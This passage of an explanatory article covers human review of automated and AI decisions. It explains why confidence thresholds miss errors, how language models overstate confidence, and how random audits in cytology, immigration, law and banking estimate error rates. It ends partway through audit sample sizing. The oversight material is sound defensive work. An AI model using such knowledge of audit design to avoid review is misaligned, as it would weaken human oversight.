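# When automated decisions go to human review for reasons other than low confidence

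## Confidence thresholds and the errors they let through

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes and puts into effect, unless a rule first sends it to a person. Organisations use such systems to block suspicious payments, sort patients by urgency, match records and take down posts. For each case, the system produces an answer and a confidence score, a number estimating how likely the answer is to be right. Software compares the score with a confidence threshold that the organisation has set in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the decision takes effect without anyone looking at it. Otherwise, it goes to a person, who can confirm or change it.

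Yes-or-no decisions often need two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a system that estimates the probability that the answer is yes, rejects cases below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to reviewers. If the probabilities are accurate and the reviewers never err, as the paper assumes, a review helps most at a probability of 0.5, where the system would be wrong half the time, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This is a strong argument for confidence thresholds, because reviewers are scarce and thresholds send them the cases the system is most likely to get wrong.

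A person can review an automated decision before or after it takes effect. Review before effect delays the decision until someone has checked it. Review after effect causes no delay, but it helps only if someone can still undo the damage. A platform can restore a post it removed yesterday more easily than a hospital can recall a patient it sent home.

A land-records project in Bangladesh shows a threshold working well. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in government use, that reads scanned register pages and drafts the typed record. A page gets a quick check if every field on it scores at least 0.99, and a field-by-field review otherwise. A second person approves every record, so all review happens before the record takes effect, and the threshold only determines how closely the first person checks.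 The team had correct transcriptions of its test pages, so it could count the errors the threshold missed. Of the 2,702 index pages that qualified for the quick check, about 53% of the total, 19 contained an error. The threshold sent 97.2% of the faulty pages to full review.

### A worked example

Few operators have the right answers to hand. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and the reviewers have time for 10,000. They take the 10,000 with the lowest scores and find that 20% are wrong, which makes 2,000 errors. The other 90,000 decisions are much better, with only 1% wrong. But 1% of 90,000 is 900, and those 900 errors take effect unseen. They are 31% of all the errors the system made. (The example also flatters the reviewers, who in practice miss some errors, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence points the other way.)

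Raising the threshold requires many more reviews for each additional error caught. Reviewers found 2,000 errors in the first 10,000 decisions they checked, but at an error rate of 1%, they would find only about 100 in another 10,000. That rate can't be estimated from the reviewers' files, which would look the same whether 0.1% of the remaining decisions were wrong (90 errors) or 5% (4,500 errors). To measure it, someone has to check a sample of the decisions that the threshold let through.

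If the confidence scores were calibrated, the operator could use them to estimate how many unreviewed decisions are wrong. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the system is right, so that 95% of decisions scored 0.95 are correct. If the 90,000 unreviewed decisions had calibrated scores averaging 0.99, the operator could expect about 900 errors but would not know which decisions were wrong.

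Ranking, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones, is separate from calibration. Good ranking lets a threshold pick out errors, while calibration lets the operator know how many remain. Ranking can depend heavily on how engineers compute the score. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. When Munim and colleagues scored a page by the lowest token probability in any field, a correct page outscored a faulty one about 95% of the time. When they used the probability of each field's first token instead, with the same model and pages, this fell to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The first token is a poor guide because the misread digit in a long number is often not the first.

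### Four ways a threshold fails

A confidence threshold lets errors through when the system is confidently wrong, when the incoming cases have changed, when many errors share one cause, and when the harm of an error is unrelated to the score.

Confident errors occur even when confidence scores are informative. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compares an AI grader's marks with the official human marks. The grader's high-confidence marks were much closer to the official ones than the rest were. On one exam with 1,898 question parts, 1,724 were graded with high confidence and had no review flag. Accepting all of these would have let through 87 marks that differed from the official mark by more than a point, or about one in twenty.

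Researchers have studied such errors for at least fifteen years, usually under the name "unknown unknowns". In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, considered a firm whose model scores web pages for hate speech to keep advertisements off hateful pages. Cardholders eventually report fraudulent payments, but nobody tells this firm when a hateful page passes as harmless, so the error can stay hidden for good. The usual remedy was to have people check the pages the model was least certain about, but Attenberg and colleagues objected that this finds only the "known unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* later made the same point with the example of cat photographs, which people check only when the model is unsure.

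Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find pages that a model had misclassified, with a bonus that rose with the model's confidence, up to 50 cents a page. For hate speech, 27% of the pages that workers submitted were real errors, compared with 9% of the pages that checkers drew at random from each confidence band. For adult content, the figures were above 25% for workers and 16% for checkers. A quarter of the errors that the workers found were pages the model had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. Because the workers were searching for errors, these percentages do not measure how common confident errors are, but they show that untrained people could find many of them in models that did well on standard tests.

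A change in the incoming cases can produce many confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn only colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because the score rests on what the model learned from its training photographs, which included no white dogs.

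Smaller changes can also make a threshold less reliable. Munim and colleagues found that 0.965 was the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy in one set of 14 villages. When they applied it to 15 others, the pages it passed were 98.7% correct. Even at a stricter threshold of 0.99, accuracy on passed pages fell below 99% in five of the 15 villages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of its quick-checked pages.

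Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a larger shift when he changed only the material around the evidence. He asked six commercial models 41 questions about made-up financial documents, several times each, first giving them only the documents that held the answers and then, in a separate condition, the whole folder, including irrelevant papers. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, 5.2% of its answers were wrong with only the relevant documents and 11.1% with the full folder. Its average stated confidence in those answers fell only from 94.5 to 93.5, so an operator watching the scores would have had little sign that the error rate had doubled.

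A confidence threshold can let through errors that share a cause, even when the scores are calibrated. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, imagine a system that gives every answer a score of 0.8. Exactly 80% of the answers are right, so calibration is perfect, and the wrong 20% all confuse minutes with hours. A threshold of 0.75 lets all of those errors through, and a threshold of 0.85 sends every answer to a person. Rescaling the scores cannot help, because the time conversions have the same score as the other answers. A person who read a few dozen of the answers would probably spot the pattern.

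The 900 errors in the worked example are a nuisance if they are scattered evenly, but if they all fall on one clinic's claims or one group of applicants, they hurt the same people every time, and an overall error rate of 1% hides this. There is some evidence that confident errors cluster. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the mistakes their workers had found, and it learned to sort them well, which would be hard if the mistakes were unrelated to one another. A second AI model from another company is not a fully independent check either. The six models that Sánchez tested tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between pairs was 0.43 under his original scoring and 0.21 under a revised one, where zero would mean no relation.

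A confidence score measures the chance of an error but not its consequences. In a land register, a plot number and the street name in the owner's address may both score 0.99, but one wrong digit in the plot number attaches land to the wrong record, while a misspelt street name will usually do less harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formalizes this point. The score below which review is worthwhile depends on the loss from an error, the cost of a review and the share of errors that remain after it, so one threshold for all fields is not generally the best choice.

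### Overconfidence in language models

Many older classifiers produce a probability as part of their ordinary calculation. Companies that sell access to language models often withhold the models' internal probabilities, so operators prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this score is sometimes usable but often far too high.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol is the clearest case in Sánchez's test. With the small folder, its stated confidence was 90 or more on all 123 answers and averaged 98.5, while 82.9% of the answers were correct. A threshold of 90 would have sent nothing to a person and let 21 wrong answers take effect. Across the six models with the full folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. However, Sánchez's grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and a provisional correction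 lowered the share to about half.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grows on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to put a probability on each. On the 87 that proved to be clear and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances. It settled 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A cut-off on such scores could still direct a reviewer's attention sensibly, but reading the scores as success rates would overstate the model's success by a factor of six on average.

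Models differ a good deal in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent Google models in the test, came last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, stated too little confidence on all four kinds of question, which causes needless reviews but lets fewer errors through.

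A model's stated confidence may be useless on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six leading models misjudge an author's age, found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. It depended mostly on which model had answered.

Training is part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The paper cites a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) that the reward models used in this training score confident-sounding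 responses higher whether or not they are correct. The tuned models also gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score is a simple fix that removed much of the excess. The experiments, however, used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which are well behind today's leading models.

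An organisation pays for fewer reviews when its confidence score ranks errors well. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit patient records and used the agents' stated confidence to decide which verdicts to send to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching the target of 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

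### The other triggers

A trigger is any rule that sends a decision to human review, and a low confidence score is only one of them. A random audit sends decisions picked by chance, whatever their score, because otherwise nobody would learn how often the confident ones are wrong. A sensitive class is a category of case, person, data or output that people always review, or review more often, because the organisation has reason not to trust the score there. A stakes rule sends decisions to review when an error would be costly, hard to reverse or damaging to someone's rights, because even a small chance of such an error may justify a review. A legal requirement sends a decision to a person because the law says someone must be involved, however accurate the system is.

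Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), a commercial service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes some of these rules. It sends the output of other AI software to human reviewers, who may be the customer's own staff, a contractor's staff, or workers on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs*, the customer sets the acceptable confidence level and the business rules that trigger a review.

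AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract* lists three conditions for human review of forms read by its Textract software. A form goes to a person if an important field has a low score, if an important field is missing, or if the form falls into a random sample, whose percentage the customer sets between 0.01 and 100. The missing-field condition catches what a threshold can't, because a field that the software never found has no score to compare. Customers can set a separate threshold for each field, which lets them adjust roughly for how much an error in that field matters. The random selection is fixed for each input, so submitting the same form again does not change whether a person sees it.

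Customers can combine the conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a person reviews every pay date with a score below 60 and a random 5% of those with a score above 90. A pay date scored between 60 and 90 meets neither condition, so it goes through with no chance of review. None of the three conditions refers to a legal duty or to the kind of person affected. A customer who needed a rule based on either had to write it into their own software.

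AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* says that A2I closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS plans security and availability improvements but no new features. Mechanical Turk and Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, closed to new customers on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. An organisation starting now has to build these conditions itself or buy them elsewhere.

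## Random audits of decisions the system was sure about

In the worked example, 90,000 decisions took effect without anyone seeing them. A random audit can estimate how many were wrong without checking them all. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 at random and find 10 errors. That is an error rate of 1%, so the operator can expect roughly 900 errors among the 90,000. Because reviewers see only the sample, they can correct only those 10 errors, and the other 890 or so still stand.

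### Running an audit

Whoever runs the audit first defines the population, the full set of decisions to sample from. This is usually every decision that took effect without human review in a given month or quarter. Some decisions are easy to leave out by accident. In the AWS example, a sample of the pay dates scored above 90 would miss those scored between 60 and 90. Cases also drop out when software fails to process them. Relativity, a legal software company, sells an AI tool that sorts documents in lawsuits and gives a score of −1 to any it can't process. According to Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, these documents have their own error rate and are not included in the estimate of how many relevant documents the tool missed.

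Software then draws the sample. Every decision has a selection probability, the known chance that the audit will pick it. In the simplest design, this is the same for all decisions and equals the audit rate, the share of otherwise unreviewed decisions that go to audit. Unequal probabilities require weighting the results afterwards. A supervisor who picks files that look odd will probably find more errors per file, but can't use them to calculate the overall error rate. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the late 1990s, makes this distinction for medical laboratories. It describes focused review as useful for finding problem staff or practices, and random review as the only basis for calculating a laboratory's error rate or comparing it with another's.

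The review should be blind, so that the reviewer sees the case but not the system's answer or why the case was selected. A reviewer who knows that the system confidently approved a case may read it less closely, knowing that most such approvals are right. Putting audit cases in the ordinary queue, unmarked, hides both the answer and the reason for selection.

The reviewer then works through the whole case as if the system had not already decided it. How much time to allow depends on what the audit is meant to measure. CDC wanted rescreeners to examine a slide field by field, just as the first reader had, because an exhaustive search would not reproduce normal practice. That approach suits a comparison between laboratories. An operator who wants to know how often its system is wrong has reason to allow more time than usual. Reviewers should also finish every case. Relativity drops skipped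 documents from its statistics and urges customers not to skip any, since an audit that leaves out its hardest cases will probably undercount errors.

When the reviewer and the system disagree, either may be wrong. In a Brazilian study of 6,135 cervical smears, *Eficiência do pré-escrutínio rápido, revisão aleatória de 10%* (Tavares, 2007), two more specialists read each suspect smear separately. Their answer stood if they agreed; otherwise a third specialist read the smear and a meeting settled the diagnosis. Everyone worked blind until that meeting. This procedure removes false alarms, but smears that every earlier reader had called negative were not read again, so any errors those readers shared went uncounted. An operator can estimate such errors by also sending a few of the agreed cases to the extra readers.

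Lastly, the auditor records the result of every audited case, including those where everyone agreed, because the error rate is calculated over all of them. A useful record also includes the system's version and score, the probability that the case would be selected, the reviewer's first answer, the final answer and the kind of error, if any. The first answer is needed to calculate how often reviewers were wrong.

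### Three purposes

Random selection and blind review matter most when an audit's purpose is to measure the error rate. Such audits also require patience, since reviewers checking a good system will see long runs of correct decisions.

Random audits can also find unknown kinds of error, because nobody has to guess in advance what the errors look like. However, they are slow to find rare ones. If one decision in 1,000 has a certain fault, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one example, and reviewers may not recognise a pattern from a single example. Directed searches, such as the paid hunt for a model's mistakes in *Beat the Machine*, can do better. An organisation can use both methods, provided it excludes the cases from the directed search when it calculates the error rate.

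Audits may also keep people from relying on the system. Staff who know that some machine-approved cases will come back for full assessment have a reason to stay alert, and they keep practising the judgement that the software has taken over. Applicants who have worked out what the software approves can't be sure that a file tailored to it will avoid human review. Audits have these effects only if people know they happen and can't predict which cases will be picked. This benefit is also the hardest to verify, because it consists of lapses and frauds that never occur.

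### One negative smear in ten

The best-studied audit of this kind predates modern AI. In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines a smear of cervical cells under a microscope. Under the US federal rule, *§ 493.1274 Standard: Cytology*, a technical supervisor must confirm every slide on which the first reader sees abnormal cells. A negative can go out on one person's reading. It resembles a confident automated decision in that the first reader sees no cause for doubt and nobody else looks. (Software now takes part in some of this reading. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* concerns one such product, which images slides and applies an AI algorithm.)

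The rule, part of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the gynaecologic cases that these readers call negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must rescreen them before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory selects cases at random from its whole caseload, but the selection must include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately. According to its magazine, CAP Today, the sample should now include women who tested positive for high-risk HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and some laboratories rescreen all negative cases from these women.

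Laboratories must also use the results of the 10% review to help set each reader's workload limit. The supervisor reassesses this limit at least every six months, and it can never exceed 100 slides in 24 hours.

A laboratory that rescreens a random tenth of its negatives will, on average, catch at most a tenth of the cases it missed. In CDC's worked example of 1,000 slides, the first reader finds 20 positives, and a rescreen of all 980 negatives finds five more. The first reader therefore missed 5 of the 25 positive cases, a false-negative rate of 20%. A 10% rescreen would cover 98 of the negatives and find half a missed case on average. About three times in five, it would find none. The rescreen must include higher-risk patients, which raises the yield somewhat, but the laboratory then can't treat the whole sample as random when it calculates a rate.

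The same five errors make up a much smaller share, 0.5%, of the 980 negative reports. People often confuse this share with the false-negative rate. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* found published false-negative rates ranging from under 1% to 93%, in part because some studies had reported the share of negatives that were wrong as the false-negative rate. In one study of 19,474 smears, 2% of the negatives were wrong, while the false-negative rate was 30%. An operator that reports an error rate of 0.5% among unreviewed decisions may still be missing a fifth of the cases it most wants to find.

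Rescreeners also miss abnormal smears. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites an earlier trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of missed cases when even mildly atypical cells counted as abnormal, and none when the threshold was higher. At 30%, rescreening a random tenth of the negatives would catch 3% of the missed cases. These misses also make the measured false-negative rate too low. In CDC's example, rescreeners who caught 30% would find one or two of the five missed cases in the 980 negatives, and the laboratory would report a false-negative rate of about 7% instead of the true 20%. The paper notes that most US laboratories reported finding well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure for routine Pap smears at around 80%.

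Several laboratories have tried other ways of using the same effort. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues compared three methods on the same 6,135 smears in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (2008), the published version of the Brazilian study. In rapid prescreening, someone looks quickly at every slide before the ordinary reading.

| Method | Slides checked | Missed cases found | Time needed |
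|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random review | A random tenth of negatives | 7 | 1 unit |
| Review by clinical risk | Negatives from higher-risk women | 32 | 2 units |
| Rapid prescreening | Every slide | 132 | 2 units |

In the same amount of time, the quick look at every slide found about nine times as many missed cases as the random review. It increased the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory caught from 71.3% to 92.2%, while neither of the other methods changed that share significantly. It also produced more false alarms, and about a third of the smears it flagged were normal. According to the dissertation, the random review found none of the high-grade lesions, the kind most likely to become cancer.

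The random review measured missed cases better than the table suggests. It found 7 abnormal smears in a tenth of the negatives, which implies about 70 overall, while prescreening found 132. But the dissertation reports that the random reviewers recognised only 53.8% of the abnormal smears they saw, which fits 7 out of 13. Thirteen in a tenth of the negatives implies about 130 overall. With so few cases, the close match is partly luck, but it shows why an audit needs an estimate of how many cases its own reviewers miss.

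Prescreening can supply that estimate. The laboratory that Renshaw and colleagues studied, at McGill University in Montreal, prescreened 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds each. A different person then read each slide in full without knowing the first result. The laboratory could then count how many of the abnormal slides confirmed by the full readings had also been flagged by the prescreeners. If the prescreeners had flagged 60% of those, and also flagged six abnormal slides that the full readers missed, the full readers probably missed about ten, since six is 60% of ten. After this correction, the full readers caught 85% of abnormal smears in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, and individual readers ranged from 64% to 100%. The method assumes that the abnormal slides the full readers missed are no harder for prescreeners to catch than the rest. They probably are harder, so even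 the corrected figures may be too high.

Laboratories have used machines to choose slides for rescreening since the 1990s. In *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, Marshall and colleagues (1999) used a device called AutoPap to pick which negative slides a person should see again. The year before, their laboratory had rescreened a random 10% plus slides from high-risk patients. Compared with that year, and after adjusting for volume, they found 2.3 times as many missed cases in the mildest category, 2.8 times as many low-grade lesions and 5.6 times as many high-grade ones. However, with AutoPap the laboratory rescreened 7,965 of its 31,240 negatives, about a quarter. If it had rescreened close to the legal minimum the year before, the additional rescreening alone might explain most of the gain in the milder categories, though not the gain in high-grade lesions.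 A rival device, Papnet, did less well. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) reports on a trial with 5,478 smears at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, where machine-assisted rescreening found a few more cases than manual rescreening, at a relatively high cost.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that in 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England rapidly reviewed all slides that the first reader had called normal or inadequate. At least two of the Welsh laboratories added known positive slides to test whether the reviewers would notice them, a control that an ordinary rescreen of negatives lacks.

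The US rule also requires a targeted search. When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her normal smears from the previous five years. These searches find many errors. CDC's appendix lists one in which 7.5% of such smears contained a precancerous lesion or worse, while a random sample of 2,124 negatives yielded only 0.2%, even counting milder changes. A laboratory that used the first figure as its general error rate would greatly overestimate it.

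Rescreening a random tenth of decisions is a poor use of reviewers' time if the goal is to catch missed cases. The reason to do it is to measure how often cases are missed, and even that estimate needs a correction for the cases the rescreeners miss themselves.

### Canada's approval-only immigration tools

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software approve applications, but according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC started in 2018 with visitor visa applications from China and India, added a model for all other countries in January 2022, and has since launched tools for spouses, visitor records and work permits.

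IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of the routine ones, which an officer would very probably have approved. All other applications go to an officer for a full manual review. An officer then runs security and criminal checks on every applicant and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's eligibility approval. But according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives some applicants final approval with no officer involved for electronic travel authorisations and an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians.

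An approval-only tool can't wrongly turn anyone away, which removes the error most damaging to applicants, but it can still approve someone who does not qualify. A person wrongly approved for a visa has no reason to complain, and the officer who takes over the file is mainly looking for security problems. Some of these errors will therefore be found only if a person rechecks approved cases.

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the department randomly redirects "a certain percentage" of the visa applications picked for automatic approval to full human review, to check that the system is fair and works as intended. It doesn't give the percentage, so an outsider can't judge how small a problem the audit would detect. The same document reports that the tool makes eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster.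 Redirected files presumably lose that time saving.

Data scientists from another ministry, Global Affairs Canada, reviewed the design of a tool for International Experience Canada, a work permit programme, before IRCC launched the tool in November 2023. The tool follows fixed rules that people wrote and uses no machine learning. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that the reviewers called the tool highly accurate and had no significant concerns about its use. But they warned of automation bias, in that officers who knew the tool had approved an applicant's eligibility might be less strict in the remaining checks. IRCC replied that twice a week the system would pick a random sample of applications for processing staff to assess fully by hand, in part so that officers would not come to depend on the tool.

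The department also left the tool's rules out of the officers' manual, and it takes a similar approach with visitor visas. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that, according to the visa tool's published impact assessment, officers learn neither its rules nor the results of its analysis. Hiding the rules stops an officer from copying the tool's reasoning. It does less to address the reviewers' worry, because an officer who receives a file with the eligibility part already complete can presumably guess that the tool completed it.

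Officers might also treat a file as suspect because the tool did not approve it. IRCC acknowledged in its reply that such applications could face more refusals once the tool was in use, and it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. An audit of approved files alone can't show whether the training works. It could help indirectly if the sampled files were added to the manual queue unmarked, because officers could no longer be sure that a file in the queue lacked the tool's approval. The effect would be slight at a low audit rate. IRCC could test for the problem more directly by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants before and after a launch.

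The audit may also matter to applicants. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, but people try to work them out. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and found visa applicants comparing bank balances, asking whether a US visa would speed things up, and guessing why an officer had refused them. Most seem to be honest people trying to understand an opaque process, but the same guesswork could help a dishonest applicant build a file that looks routine. With random full reviews, a human might still read that file.

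Checking whether decisions are correct can miss other harms. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Resident* (2023) examined the tool for spouses already living in Canada. It found that IRCC had a quality plan to verify that the tool reached the same decision as an officer would, but that nobody monitored waiting times. Applications with an automatic eligibility approval took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. Almost all applications from Haitian citizens went to manual processing, and these applicants waited twice as long for a decision. Harder cases may explain some of the difference, but the department had not examined this. The quality check could have found every automatic approval correct while applicants sent to manual processing waited longer.

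### Sampling below the line in law and banking

Lawyers and bank investigators also use random audits. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software scores the documents, and people read only those above a cut-off. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents below the cut-off, and the elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant. Relativity's formula divides false negatives by the sum of false negatives and true negatives, the same calculation as the 5 out of 980 in the cytology example.

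Suppose the software sets aside 900,000 documents, and lawyers read 1,500 of them and find six that are relevant. The elusion rate is 0.4%, which implies about 3,600 relevant documents in the pile. That is 3.5% of all relevant documents if the software correctly found 100,000, but more than a quarter if it found 10,000. A low elusion rate is therefore weak evidence of a good search when relevant documents are rare. Relativity reports the elusion rate alongside recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found, with a 95% confidence interval for each. With six relevant documents in 1,500, the interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 1,300 to 7,800 missed documents.

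The result also depends on where the lawyers put the cut-off. Relativity's tool scores readable documents from 0 to 4, with 2 meaning borderline relevant and 3 relevant. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 moves the borderline documents to the discard pile, so the lawyers have less to read, but the elusion rate will usually rise. Relativity draws its validation sample from the whole collection, often early in a case, which lets customers compare cut-offs before choosing one. However, the sample then includes some documents that the lawyers would have read anyway. Relativity also treats the reviewers' answers as correct when it calculates its statistics, so if they overlook half of the relevant documents in the sample, the reported elusion rate will be half the true one.

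Banks also check activity that their anti-money-laundering software did not flag. The software raises an alert when a customer's activity crosses a line, such as cash deposits of more than $9,000 in a week, and investigators ordinarily review only the alerts. In below-the-line testing, the bank samples activity below the line, such as deposits of between $7,000 and $9,000, and investigators treat each case as though it had raised an alert. If they find almost nothing suspicious, the line can stay. If they find cases that the bank should have reported to the authorities, the bank lowers the line and tests the next band down.

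The sample usually comes from a band just under the threshold, so it helps the bank set the threshold but not estimate how much laundering it misses overall. A launderer who uses invoices and never deposits cash will not appear in any band of a cash rule. Finding that person by chance would require a sample of all customers, and laundering is so rare that most samples the bank could afford to review would contain no launderers. Investigators also judge only whether activity looks suspicious, and the bank seldom learns whether it was criminal.

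### What an audit cannot show

A reviewer usually works from the same evidence as the system, so even a careful review can't reveal what that evidence leaves out. CDC distinguishes laboratory errors, where the reader overlooks abnormal cells on the slide, from sampling errors, where the clinician's brush didn't collect them. Rescreening can find only laboratory errors. Similarly, a visa officer who repeats a full assessment will accept a good forgery that the software accepted, unless the officer asks for new evidence.

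The outcome may also be missing. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A lender may know that 97% of its approved borrowers repaid but not how many rejected applicants would have. A model trained on those records learns only from approved applicants, so it may keep refusing a group that would have repaid.

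Human review of refused applications does not solve this. The reviewer may find an arithmetic mistake or a document that the software misread, but can only predict, as the model did, whether the applicant would have repaid. If the reviewer and the model learned from the same past loans, they may agree and both be wrong.

Some lenders approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse and track whether they repay. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 people but lends to 200 of them chosen at random, and 170 repay. About 85% of the whole group would probably have repaid on those terms. If the lender needs a 90% repayment rate to break even, its refusals were sound for the group as a whole, though the 200 may include a type of applicant who repaid much more reliably. The lender loses money on the other 30 loans, and the borrowers who defaulted are left with damaged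 credit and perhaps debts they would have been better off without. Lenders can limit the harm by keeping the loans small and leaving out applicants whom the model rates as almost certain to default, but then they learn nothing about those applicants.

A cheaper method uses differences between human decision-makers. If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, a strict officer's applicants should resemble a lenient officer's. The outcomes of the lenient officer's additional approvals then show how some of the applicants the strict officer refused would have fared. The method gives no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse, and it fails if difficult cases go to particular officers.

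Random approval is unacceptable where a wrong approval could be disastrous. No hospital would send home a random sample of the patients its software had flagged as in danger, even though their outcomes would show how many of the warnings were false.

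## How many decisions to audit

In the earlier example, an audit of 1,000 unreviewed decisions found 10 errors, which suggested about 900 among all 90,000. A different random 1,000 could easily have contained 6 errors or 15, so the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 430 to 1,650 errors among the 90,000. An operator who has to report the error rate may need a narrower range, but one who only wants a warning if the rate has reached 1% needs far fewer audits.

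The formulas below assume that every decision has the same chance of selection and that reviewers recognise every error they see.

### Estimating the error rate

Count each audited decision as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the share in random samples of n decisions varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. With z for that multiplier and d for the margin of error the operator will accept, d = z√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives the sample size:

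n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

Estimating an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 audits. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin to a quarter of a point takes four times as many audits, about 6,100.

The formula requires a value for p, which the audit is meant to estimate. Operators can use the result of the last audit or a small pilot, preferably rounded up. If the operator plans for 1% and the true rate is 2%, auditing 1,520 decisions gives a margin of 0.7 points instead of 0.5. The most cautious assumption is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, but a half-point margin would then require auditing more than 38,000 decisions.

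Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, planned for that worst case and accepted a wider margin. They used AI to sort 19,405 research records by whether they concerned decision trees, a type of predictive model. A person then judged 1,000 of the records without seeing the AI's labels, which gave a worst-case margin of 3.02 points. The person and the AI disagreed on only about 3% of records, which narrows the margin to about one point.

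The calculation includes a correction for population size, which matters when the sample is a large share of the population. If the basic formula gives n₀ and there are N decisions, the corrected number is n₀N/(n₀ + N − 1). The 1,520 audits fall to about 865 for a population of 2,000, but only to about 1,500 for 90,000. Population size hardly matters beyond that, so a system that makes a million decisions needs almost the same number of audits as one that makes 100,000.

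### Finding at least one error

The margin formula does not work when an audit finds no errors. Setting p = 0 gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that the system never makes errors. This case needs a different calculation, which starts from the probability of finding no errors in a sample.
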